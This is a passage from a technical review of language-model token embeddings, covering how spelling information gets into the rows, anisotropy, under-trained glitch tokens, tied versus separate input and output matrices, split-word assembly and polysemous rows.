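The reason is the way byte-pair encoding, the most common kind of tokenizer, builds tokens. It starts from single characters and merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules, applying earlier rules first. If the rule that joins "t" and "h" comes early, a token ending in "t" will rarely come before one starting with "h", because the tokenizer will usually have joined the two letters already. A token's letters therefore affect which tokens tend to follow it, and a language model learns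 these patterns. With simplified merge rules, accuracy was 62.4 per cent. It dropped to 50.1 per cent when Sato and Sasano randomly swapped tokens of the same length after the merging, which destroyed the patterns.

English spelling has a similar effect. Another experiment cut normal text into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Accuracy was 50.1 per cent for pieces that begin a word but 80.3 per cent for later pieces, whose letters depend on the piece before. In models that took whole words as tokens, associations between spelling and meaning (as in "slip" and "slide") and grammatical endings each seemed to contribute 3 or 4 percentage points. These models were small and trained only on English, so the proportions may differ in larger ones.

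Information about both spelling and meaning enters the rows through the contexts in which a token occurs. A row can contain both, so a probe that finds spelling in it doesn't show that it lacks meaning. But a cluster of words with similar endings may look semantic even if its rows mainly reflect form.

### Models that spell better than their rows

In more recent models, the rows reveal only part of the spelling that the model can produce. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters a few examples of spelled-out words, followed by a new token to spell. Llama 3 8B spelled 94 per cent of the tokens perfectly. They then trained classifiers to predict each letter from the token's row. For three of the four models, the classifiers identified the first letter more than 80 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell steadily for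 later letters. For the fourth, Amber, even the first letter was hard to recover. Classifiers that used vectors from later layers were much more accurate, and in Llama 3 their accuracy rose sharply around the middle layers.

For spelling, the placeholder reading seems at least partly right, in that the row identifies the token and later layers supply many of its letters. But the comparison between the classifiers and the model's layers isn't quite even, because the classifiers had to spell tokens they had not seen in training, while the layers had been trained with all of them and could have memorised each spelling. The classifiers also had to be non-linear, since linear ones failed to extract the letters from the rows.

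It is unclear whether models would benefit from more spelling information in their rows. Itzhak and Levy trained a set of rows to encode spelling before they trained the rest of the model, but after 1,000 steps the model predicted no better than one whose rows started out random. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), however, reports that adding character structure to the token embeddings improved models of several sizes, even on benchmarks with no obvious connection to spelling.

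### The directions that rows share

Mean-centring goes back to Mu and Viswanath (2017), who found in *All-but-the-Top* that older word vectors, such as those from word2vec and GloVe, share a large mean vector and have a few dominating directions. Removing both improved results on word similarity, categorisation, analogy and sentence tasks. Shravan describes these directions as encoding frequency rather than meaning.

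The mean row can't tell words apart, because it is the same for all of them. A dominating direction can do so, if common words extend further along it than rare ones. Suppose the first coordinate is large for common words and the second reflects meaning. "House" has the row (6, 2), "time" has (6, −2) and the rarer word "abode" has (1, 2). If the mean row of the whole vocabulary is (3.5, 0), the cosines are these:

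| Pair | Original rows | Mean row subtracted | First coordinate also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| house, time | 0.80 | 0.22 | −1 |
| house, abode | 0.71 | −0.22 | 1 |

In the original rows, "house" has a high cosine with both "time" and its near-synonym "abode", but the cosine with "time" is higher because "house" and "time" are both common words. Subtracting the mean lowers both cosines but still leaves "house" closer to "time". Only removing the frequency direction brings "house" closer to "abode", which is why Mu and Viswanath also removed the top directions. Shravan only subtracted the mean, so frequency could still have influenced the neighbour lists.

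Shravan also measured the shared component in the six current models:

| Model | Average cosine between rows, before centring | Length of the mean row |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

By these figures, centring would make little difference to a typical pair of rows in any of these models except SmolLM2, although Shravan calls it essential. Shravan attributes SmolLM2's high average to small size and limited training, but Gemma 3 1B was trained on the same number of tokens, 2 trillion, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

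The paper also describes GPT-OSS as about 60 times more anisotropic (more unevenly spread over directions) than Llama, based on the length of the mean row. This is misleading because multiplying every row by 100 makes the mean row 100 times longer without changing any cosine. If the rows within each model have similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly the squared length of the mean row divided by the squared length of a typical row. GPT-OSS's rows would then be about 98 units long and Llama's about 1. Relative to row length, the component that the rows share is smaller in GPT-OSS than in Llama.

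Frequency still affects the rows of recent models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the logarithm of a token's frequency has a correlation of about −0.5 with the mean distance of the token's row from a centroid, or average position. The relationship was much weaker in EuroBERT. The cosine between two rows can therefore partly reflect how common the words are, even where the average cosine is close to zero.

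Centring can bring cosines closer to human judgements without making them better reflect how the model uses the rows. The model receives the original rows, and subtracting their mean would generally change its predictions. Most transformers normalise each vector before applying a linear layer, and the component that all rows share affects the vector's length and therefore how much normalisation rescales the rest. Without normalisation, the shared component would not affect the difference between a linear layer's outputs for two tokens.

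### Tokens that training barely touched

Some tokens have readable labels but rows that were barely trained. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, often from different text, so a string that was common in the tokenizer's text may be almost absent from the model's training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such tokens in a wide range of open models.

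The method for finding rarely trained tokens depends on whether the model has separate input and output matrices. If it does, the input row of a token that never occurs in the training data gets no gradient. The row stays at its initial value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero if training applies weight decay. For example, with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step would multiply the row by 0.99997, leaving about 5 per cent of its length after 100,000 steps. Unusually short input rows are therefore a sign of rarely trained tokens.

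This doesn't work for a shared matrix, because each training step also updates the rows through their use at the output. A token that never occurs is never the correct next token, so training keeps lowering its score, which pushes the rows of all such tokens in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of tokens they knew to be unused, such as reserved ones, and looked for other rows with a high cosine similarity to this average. In a shared matrix, then, two rows can be close together simply because their tokens were both missing from the training text.

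For the open model OLMo, Land and Bartolo could compare these measures with how often each token occurred in training, and the two matched closely, from unseen tokens to the most common ones. They also tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens in each model with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent. This confirmed 175 tokens in OLMo, while testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191.

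The number of confirmed under-trained tokens depends heavily on how closely the tokenizer's training text matches the model's. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer was trained on the same text as the model, had only 10. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training data and had 178 in the main comparison. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL both use GPT-2's tokenizer, but GPT-J had 200 and GPT-2 XL had 67. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Llama 3 8B had 556 confirmed tokens.

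When these tokens appear in a prompt, models may produce garbled text or make things up, so people call them "glitch tokens". These failures are expected on both the lexical-entry reading, where the row contains no meaning for later layers to use, and the placeholder reading, where the later layers have never learned what the code stands for. They therefore can't be used to tell which reading is right. The repetition test is also limited in a model with separate input and output matrices, because training has lowered the token's output score and the model might be unable to write the token even if its input row were good.

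*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two other ways to find such tokens. GlitchHunter, from 2024, also uses the embeddings, building a graph from them and looking for dense groups of abnormal tokens. Its developers studied 182,517 tokens across seven models. The more recent GlitchMiner instead searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, so it doesn't need to assume that the rows are short or point in a particular direction. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged and retokenizes the text to avoid the problem token. If a model can handle the same string when it is encoded as other, well-trained tokens, the fault lies in how the model processes the original token rather than in a general inability to handle the string.

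## Input, output and shared embedding matrices

Sharing one matrix between input and output makes it harder to find under-trained tokens and to read the rows as meanings. The input matrix E has to provide vectors that later layers can use, while the output matrix U has to give the right next token a higher score than other tokens. Both have one labelled row per token, so people can read either as word meanings, but a row that works well for input isn't necessarily good for output, or vice versa.

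### A model with no hidden layers

The difference is easiest to see in a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use as a starting point for analysing larger ones. The model looks up the row e_α for the current token α and multiplies it directly by U. Leaving out normalisation, the score for ν as the next token is

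u_ν · e_α

This model cannot use earlier tokens, so at best it can learn how often each token follows another. A token's row in E affects only the predictions of what comes after that token, while its row in U affects only the predictions of the token itself and so comes to describe what precedes it.

For example, "a" and "an" follow much the same words, so their rows in U should be similar. Their rows in E should differ, because "an" comes before vowel sounds and "a" doesn't. The rows for "am" and "is" should be similar in E, because both come before words like "not" and "going", but should differ in U, because "am" nearly always follows "I".

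If one matrix S served as both E and U, this model couldn't learn word order properly. The score for "Obama" after "Barack" would be the dot product of their rows in S, and so would the score for "Barack" after "Obama". Even after the softmax, "Obama Barack" would be exactly as common as "Barack Obama" in a long text generated by the model. To see why, let s_α and s_ν be the rows for tokens α and ν, and let Z_α be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens after α. In such a text, α occurs with a frequency proportional to Z_α, and ν follows it with probability exp(s_α · s_ν)/Z_α. The frequency of the pair is therefore proportional to exp(s_α · s_ν), which stays the same when α and ν are swapped.

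If a model with no layers between its input and output matrices used one matrix for both, a token's score for following itself would be the squared length of its row. That score is never negative, although words seldom repeat immediately. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, give this as the reason sharing harms word2vec, which has no layers between its matrices. When they made word2vec use one matrix, the correlation between its similarity scores and the human ratings in SimLex-999 fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

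In a transformer, the layers between the embedding matrix E and the unembedding matrix U can turn a vector suited to representing the current token into one suited to predicting the next. The direct path from E to U along the residual stream also contributes to the scores, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that it often handles pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama". But this path doesn't contain all the statistics of which token follows which. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that trained models stripped down to their embedding, unembedding and normalisation weights do not reproduce those statistics well. So the row for "Barack" in a full model isn't simply a list of likely next words.

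Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, extend the distinction to models with layers. Two tokens should have similar input rows if replacing one with the other leaves the model's other predictions unchanged, and similar output rows if they are equally likely in every context. Sharing a matrix assumes that two tokens that meet one condition also meet the other, which is the paper's formal version of the distributional hypothesis. When one of two interchangeable words is much rarer, as "settee" is than "sofa" in American English, they meet the first condition but not the second.

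The proof for output rows is sound. If u_α · h = u_β · h for final vectors h that span all d dimensions, then u_α = u_β. The theorem for input rows is much weaker than it looks. It limits the distance between two rows to twice the larger norm of two matrices, each containing at least one of the rows. Any two rows satisfy that limit by the triangle inequality, whatever their tokens mean. The claim about input rows is still plausible, but it rests on intuition.

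### How sharing became common

A few early language models used one matrix for both input and output without much discussion. In 2016, two groups independently recommended sharing the matrix. Press and Wolf tested this on recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Their larger network's perplexity on a standard set of news text fell from 78.4 to 74.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The network also shrank from 66 million to 51 million parameters. Its perplexity on the training text rose, so the gain probably came from less overfitting.

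Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, offered a theoretical argument. They added a term to the loss that gives the model partial credit for words similar to the correct one, measuring similarity by dot products between input rows. If e* is the input row of the correct next word, then in an idealised case, training makes

u_ν · h = e_ν · e*

for every token ν. It follows that U = EA for some square matrix A. The network can apply A to h before the output step, so a separate U adds nothing.

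This justifies sharing for a loss that already treats the input rows as a measure of similarity, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would make the two matrices alike. In a small experiment, Inan and colleagues measured the distance between the subspaces that the two matrices span, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (orthogonal). The distance was about 0.06 when they trained with only the added term and close to 1 when they trained with only the ordinary loss.

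GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, Gemma, SmolLM2 and the small Llama 3.2 models share their input and output matrices. Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and 3 and DeepSeek-V3 keep them separate. Qwen3 shares them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards. An obvious reason to share them in smaller models is that they make up more of the total parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices account for 73 per cent of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model but only 9 per cent in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

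It is less clear whether separate matrices improve predictions. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chung and others in which separating them raised a multilingual model's average score from 62.3 to 62.7. But *Leviathan* (2026) reports that separation slightly increased the loss of a 400-million-parameter model, from 2.784 to 2.801, although it added 50% more parameters. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found separate matrices better for a model of 4 million parameters and a shared one better at 75 million, the opposite of what developers' choices would suggest. *onóna* (2026) describes an intermediate design with two tables, in which the model takes the average of a token's two rows as input and scores the next token with each table separately.

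### Gradients from both ends

In a shared matrix, each row gets a gradient from the output side as well as the input-side gradient described earlier, which comes only from positions where its token occurs. For the output side, let p_ν be the probability the model gives to token ν. The loss at one position is −log p for the correct token, and its gradient with respect to the score of ν is p_ν − 1 if ν is correct and p_ν otherwise. Since the score is u_ν · h, the gradient of the row is

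(p_ν − 1)h if ν is the correct token, and p_ν h if it isn't

The softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so every row in the vocabulary gets a gradient at every position.

Suppose the four-token model reads "the" and the next token is "dog". The final vector is (1, 2), and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.3, "dog" 0.4, "the" 0.2 and "of" 0.1.

| Token | Gradient from the output side | Gradient from the input side |
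|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.3, 0.6) | none |
| dog | (−0.6, −1.2) | none |
| the | (0.2, 0.4) | the error signal at "the" |
| of | (0.1, 0.2) | none |

Training moves each row against its gradient, so the row for "dog" moves towards the final vector and the other three move away from it. Press and Wolf concluded that a shared matrix should develop much like a separate output matrix, because every row except one gets only an output update.

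The argument is weaker for modern training, which combines many positions into each step. OLMo-1B processed about 20 billion tokens in its first 10,000 steps, or 2 million per step, so fairly common tokens get both input and output gradients at nearly every step. For a rare token, p_ν may be tiny, so the output gradient may barely change the token's row even though it reaches that row at every position. The relative size of the two gradients therefore matters as well as how many rows they reach.

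### Are shared rows more like output rows?

Press and Wolf checked their prediction by computing the distances between pairs of words in each matrix. In the larger recurrent network, the distances in the shared matrix had a correlation of 0.77 with those in a separately trained output matrix and 0.45 with those in the input matrix. The distances in the two separate matrices had a correlation of 0.16.

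Lopardo and colleagues made a similar comparison for much larger transformers. One pair consisted of two 1-billion-parameter OLMo models, an earlier one with a shared matrix and a later one with separate matrices. The other pairs were GPT-Neo 2.7B (shared) with Pythia 2.8B (separate), and Qwen3 4B (shared) with Qwen3 8B (separate). Separately trained models can differ by an arbitrary rotation, so they fitted the linear map that best carried one matrix onto the other, then averaged the cosine between each token's two vectors. They also counted how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both matrices, which needs no fitted map. For Qwen3, whose two models have vectors of different sizes, they used only measures that need no such map.

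| Matrices compared | OLMo, cosine | GPT-Neo and Pythia, cosine | OLMo, same neighbours | GPT-Neo and Pythia, same neighbours | Qwen3, same neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and separate output | 0.719 | 0.637 | 73% | 41% | 71% |
| Shared and separate input | 0.525 | 0.507 | 50% | 37% | 37% |
| Separate input and separate output | 0.574 | 0.518 | 46% | 61% | 37% |

The shared matrix is closer to the output matrix than to the input matrix in every column, but only slightly closer in the neighbour lists for GPT-Neo and Pythia. In the last row, the input and output matrices of the same model are only moderately similar, even with a fitted map between them.

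Without the map, the average cosine between a token's input and output vectors is 0.012 in the OLMo model with separate matrices. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also found these vectors largely orthogonal in several models. Arbitrary rotations don't explain this, because rotating a model turns both matrices together. A low cosine makes sense for the direct path, since a high one would encourage the model to repeat the current token. But random vectors with this many dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so training may not have pushed them apart.

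The comparisons have several confounds, and each setting had only one training run. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, GPT-Neo and Pythia have different vocabularies, and the two Qwen3 models differ in size and possibly in training text.

The gap has another possible explanation. The identifiability theorem covers output rows but not separate input rows, so two training runs might produce similar output matrices and quite different input matrices. Input rows also keep more of their random starting values. In the OLMo model with separate matrices, the cosine between rows and their starting values after 20,000 steps was about 0.87 for input rows and 0.56 for output rows. No map can align one model's random numbers with another's, so the shared matrix might match the separate input matrix poorly even if both encoded similar information about words.

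### Testing the role of gradient size

Lopardo and colleagues argue that the shared matrix resembles the output matrix because the output side produces larger gradients. In the first 1,000 steps of a new OLMo-1B run with a shared matrix, output-side gradients made up about 70 per cent of the total gradient norm. To test this explanation, they trained another copy with the input-side gradients multiplied by 5. After 10,000 steps, the shared matrix's cosine similarity with the separate input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity with the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369.

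Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are smaller than the explanation predicts. Multiplying the input gradients by 5 turns a split of 30 to 70 into 150 to 70, so they should have made up about two thirds of the total, yet the matrix remained much closer to the output matrix. With one run per setting, a change of 0.006 could easily be chance.

The results after 1,000 steps are even weaker. Multiplying the input gradients by 10 changed the cosine with the input matrix from 0.172 to 0.173. Two random matrices with 50,000 rows of 2,048 numbers would have a cosine of about 0.17 after the best rotation, because the rotation can fit some of the noise. So at that stage the method detected practically no similarity to the input matrix, with or without the larger gradients. Gradient size may contribute to the resemblance, but something else must explain most of it, perhaps the number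 of rows that output gradients reach or the greater consistency of output matrices between runs.

### Does sharing make life harder for the first layers?

Lopardo and colleagues also argue that a shared matrix gives early layers worse input. Their evidence comes from the tuned lens, a method that trains a linear map (plus a constant) from the stream at a given layer to the final layer, then applies U to get predictions. They measured how far these predictions were from the model's own. At the input, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the OLMo model with a shared matrix and 7.0 bits for the one with separate matrices. The gap narrowed in later layers.

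At the input, the lens amounts to the model with no hidden layers plus one extra matrix between E and U. It therefore measures how well a linear map can predict the next token from a token's row. The model's first layers are non-linear and can use information that a linear map can't. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may compensate for the difference.

The gaps were larger for the other two pairs, at 17 against 7 bits for GPT-Neo and Pythia and 25 against 12 for Qwen3. The higher figure in each pair looks suspicious. Giving all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-Neo's vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 15.6 bits, if it is measured from the model's own predictions, as is usual for this method. The limit for Qwen3's larger vocabulary is about 17 bits. A fully trained map should do no worse than that, so part of these gaps may be due to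 incomplete training.

GPT-2 Small gives more direct evidence of how a model uses a shared row. *Copy Suppression* (2023) treats the output of the first feed-forward layer as part of an "effective embedding", because earlier work had found that later parts of the model often rely on it more than on the row itself. In a test on 3,000 documents, subtracting the original rows from the stream just after this layer changed the average loss from 3.047 to 3.044. The layer still received the rows before the subtraction, so the model needs them to identify the token, but it seems to do as well without them afterward. This result fits the idea that early layers convert a row shaped for output into something more useful as input, but it comes from one small model.

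### Earlier findings and a cleaner comparison

Like RoBERTa, BERT, GPT-2 and Gemma use one shared matrix for input and output. Findings about their "input embeddings", such as the offset tests on BERT and GPT-2, are therefore partly findings about output prediction. So are the results of editing Gemma's rows, unless the experimenters change the input and output uses separately. RoBERTa also predicts missing words from the text on both sides, so its output rows depend on the words that follow as well as those that precede. This may make the input and output jobs more similar. Lopardo and colleagues studied only models that predict the next token.

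Output rows often match human judgements better than input rows do. In Press and Wolf's small recurrent network, trained on Wikipedia text, the correlation with one set of ratings was 0.26 for the input rows and 0.50 for both the output rows and the shared rows. *Analysing Word Representation in the Input and Output Layers* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2020) found that a larger recurrent model's input vectors did nearly as well as its output vectors on similarity (0.73 against 0.77) but much worse on relatedness (0.36 against 0.54). Pythia's input rows also matched similarity much better than relatedness. The comparison is imperfect because the larger recurrent model computed its input vectors from each word's letters instead of looking them up. Still, a shared matrix may look more like a store of word meanings than a separate input matrix would, because learning to predict words gives similar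 rows to words that fit the same contexts.

Some features of the rows appear whether or not a model shares one matrix between input and output. Shravan found neighbour lists full of typographic variants in both kinds of model, and Papadimitriou and Prince found semantic structure in the separate input matrices of Pythia and OLMo-7B.

A cleaner comparison would train models on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and random starting values, and vary only whether input and output share a matrix. Researchers would fit the linear map on some tokens and measure the match on others. They would also repeat the training from several random starts to measure how well the unshared input matrices match each other, and how well the unshared output matrices do. If two input matrices matched at only 0.55, a shared matrix that matched one of them at 0.525 would be about as similar as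 anyone could expect. If they matched at 0.80, the same 0.525 would be good evidence that sharing had changed what the rows contain.

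## Split words, several senses and the effect of context

Whether or not a model shares its matrix, every row belongs to a token, and tokens don't match words one to one. A word may have no row of its own, or several rows, or a single row for several senses. Well-known tokenizers produce all three cases:

| Mismatch | Model | Word | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No row | Llama 2 7B | northeastern | " n", "ort", "he", "astern" |
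| No row | Llama 2 7B | Hawaii | " Hawai", "i" |
| No row | Llama 2 7B | hawaii | " ha", "w", "ai", "i" |
| Several rows | RoBERTa-base | God | " God", "God" and " god" are separate tokens |
| One row, several senses | GPT-2 | bank | " bank" |

The Llama examples come from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024). None of the four pieces of "northeastern" means "north" or "east", and one of them, "astern", is a nautical word for "behind". Split words are common. Pythia and OLMo share a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens, but Papadimitriou and Prince count only 28,000 of these as whole words or the beginnings of words, and English has far more words than that.

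When a word has several rows, they can lie some distance apart. In the RoBERTa clusters of Grindrod and Grindrod, the three rows for "God" are all near the centre of one cluster, but " Michael" with a leading space is near the centre of cluster 9 and "Michael" without one is near the centre of cluster 100. "John" and "Robert" are divided in the same way. Reading the meaning of one of these names from the matrix therefore requires choosing between its rows.

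### How a model assembles a split word

"Northeastern" has no row of its own, so the layers have to build a vector for it from its pieces. In a model that reads from left to right, they can't finish building it before the last piece, because earlier positions get no information from later ones.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studies the first attention layer of GPT-2 without running any text through it. Part of the attention score between two tokens is e_i · M e_j, where e_i and e_j are their rows and M combines a head's query and key matrices (normalisation also rescales the result). For the piece "tarian", the earlier token with the highest value in one head is "Liber", and for "iens" it is " sap", as in "sapiens". So the first layer uses information in the rows about which pieces belong together, though this is quite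 different from information about what the words mean.

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens next in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by training linear classifiers to identify a token, or one of its neighbours, from the vector at its position in each layer. At the last piece of a split word, or of a name like "Star Wars", the classifiers became much less accurate in the early layers at identifying both that piece and those before it. Other tokens showed no such drop. They call this "erasure" and used it to list the sequences that a model treats as units. For Llama 2, 44.9 per cent of the sequences extracted from 500 Wikipedia articles were split words or names, but the list included fewer than 2 per cent of the split words in those articles. For Llama 3, only 5 per cent of the extracted sequences were split words or names. Erasure is therefore a clear pattern on average but a poor way to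 detect individual words.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that have their own token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". To look for the reassembled word, they compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the input matrix. In Llama 2 7B, the best match at layer 15 was the whole word's row in more than 80 per cent of cases, and 93.2 per cent of the words matched in at least one layer. When they introduced a typo instead, about 40 per cent matched.

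A word that the tokenizer always splits has no row of its own to compare with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word 64 per cent of the time, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector produced the right word.

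To repeat a word, a model has to identify it but doesn't have to represent its meaning. The result still clarifies what "erasure" involves, because both studies used Llama 2 7B. If the model can write out all the pieces of a word from one vector, that vector must still determine those pieces, so the information has changed into a form that the linear classifiers can't decode.

Kaplan and colleagues tested meaning more directly by splitting country names in two and asking the model for each country's capital. It answered correctly 88 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 74 per cent when they removed a few feed-forward outputs at random, and to 41 per cent when they removed the same number of outputs that matched the country's name. The matching outputs therefore apparently helped the model retrieve facts about the country.

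Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward layer. They used pairs of artificially split words that share a piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 between its late-layer vector and the vector for the unsplit word. For "error", the similarity is only 0.48. They then copied the output of the model's second attention layer from the successful word's run into the failed word's run. On average, this closed 53 per cent of the gap between the failed run and a successful reconstruction of the first word.

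When both words began with the same piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output from the same layer closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found these two steps in all twelve models they tested. The steps took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to relative positions, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a vector for each absolute position.

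These depths are shallower than those Kaplan and colleagues found because the two methods measure different things. Copying a vector shows when later layers have enough information to finish the word, whereas the repetition test works only if the vector is already usable. Busigin and Pinter also studied only words that have their own token, so "northeastern" might work differently.

Splitting a word into more meaningful pieces doesn't necessarily improve the model's predictions. When "advanced" is split into " ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 makes nearly the same predictions as when the word is one token. When it is split into " advance" + "d", the model predicts continuations like "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" began a new word. The row for " advance" presumably contains much of the right meaning, but the model fails to combine it with the final letter.

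Kaplan and colleagues also gave split words rows of their own. They mapped the assembled vectors into E and U, then briefly refined the new rows with the rest of the model frozen. On Arabic Wikipedia, next-token accuracy was 53.2 per cent, close to the original model's 53.5. When they instead averaged the rows of a word's pieces, accuracy fell to 21.1 per cent. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in most of six models, composition is "isometric to simple addition". The two findings are compatible because sums can preserve the distances between words even if the first layer can't use the sums.

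### One row for several senses

GPT-2's single row for "bank" has to serve for both loans and rivers. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what such a vector should contain in models like word2vec. If f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the two senses occur, then

v_bank ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v_money + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v_river

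where v_money and v_river are the vectors that the senses would have had as separate words.

The proof assumes that text has a slowly changing topic, represented by a vector, and that words whose vectors have a high dot product with the topic vector are more likely to occur. Under these assumptions, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average vector of the words around it. For "bank", that average combines the averages for its financial and river contexts, weighted by how many there are of each. Because the function is linear, the vector for "bank" is an average, with the same weights, of the vectors its two senses would have separately.

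Suppose "bank" occurs 100 times, 80 of them in the financial sense. If the vectors for the two senses are (5, 0) and (0, 5), the row for "bank" is

0.8·(5, 0) + 0.2·(0, 5) = (4, 1)

The row for "bank", (4, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the financial sense and 0.24 with the river sense. In a corpus about geology, the proportions of the two senses might be reversed, and the row would be (1, 4), even though "bank" had the same two meanings.

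The senses can't be recovered from this one row, because (4, 1) is also the average of (5, 3) and (3, −1), and of infinitely many other pairs. Arora and colleagues solved this with sparse coding, which analyses the whole vocabulary together. It looks for about 2,000 directions A_j such that every word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. In symbols, it minimises

Σ_w ‖v_w − Σ_j α_wj A_j‖²

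where at most five of the weights α_wj are non-zero for each word w. Words have to share directions, so if "loan" and "deposit" need one direction and "river" and "shore" need another, "bank" will probably use both. For "tie", the method found one direction near "trousers" and "waistcoat", one near "scoreline" and "goalless", and one near "wires" and "cables". It also found one near "soprano" and "baritone", which is probably an error. Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two directions for a word are often wrong.

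They tested the formula by merging random pairs of words into artificial words with two known senses. With 1,000 such pairs, the vectors that GloVe learned had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted ones. Even when artificial words replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, the average was 0.77. Real senses are often related and harder to separate. In a test of real senses, the method had to pick the true senses of 200 ambiguous words from lists of 20 candidates. When it gave four answers per word, 65 per cent were right and it found 75 per cent of the true senses, about as well as graduate students who weren't native speakers of English.

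These experiments used GloVe, word2vec and a related method, and the proof doesn't directly apply to the rows of a transformer. Both senses of "bank" should still influence a transformer's row for the word, but training doesn't weight all occurrences equally, so each sense's share of the row may not match its frequency. One could test this by merging pairs of words in a transformer's training text and checking whether each merged word's input row is still a weighted sum of the rows for the two original words.

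### How much of the row remains in later layers

The layers then have to determine which sense of "bank" applies. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the vectors for ambiguous words in pairs of sentences, using GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. In all three models, the vectors differed most in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late ones, as measured by cosine similarity. But the next-token predictions read from these vectors differed most in the final layers. Cosine similarity therefore understates how differently a model treats the same word in two contexts.

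Some of the test sentences are less suitable than they look, such as the pair "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". These models process text from left to right, so "river" and "deposit", which come after "bank", can't affect its vector. Any difference between the two vectors for "bank" comes from the words before it, which barely indicate the sense. Other pairs, such as "grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear", have the clue before the ambiguous word. Scott and colleagues controlled for word order, but only for cosines in Llama.

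Several studies measure how much a word's contextual vectors differ from any static vector. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) collected a word's vectors from many contexts and calculated how much of their variance a single direction could explain. That share is an upper limit on how well any static vector, including the word's row in the model's embedding matrix, could replace them. According to the summary in *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), static vectors explain less than 5 per cent of the variance in BERT.

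For more recent models, *LatentLens* (2026) measured the cosine between a text token's vector in each layer and its input vector. It was often below 0.4 by layer 4. Vectors for pieces of an image changed far less, and their cosine with the input vector often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

The information in the row can survive even when the cosine is low. Suppose the row has length 1 and the layers add a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The row then makes up 1/26 of the squared length of the sum, or about 4 per cent, and its cosine with the sum is 0.20. The row is still there unchanged, and a later layer can read it as long as the added vectors have no component in its direction. The cosine is also less reliable in late layers, where *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five coordinates drive most of its variation.

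Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested how well a token can be identified from its contextual vector. For each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts, they trained a linear map from that vector to the token's input row. Tokens were easy to identify in the earliest layers and hardest to identify around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

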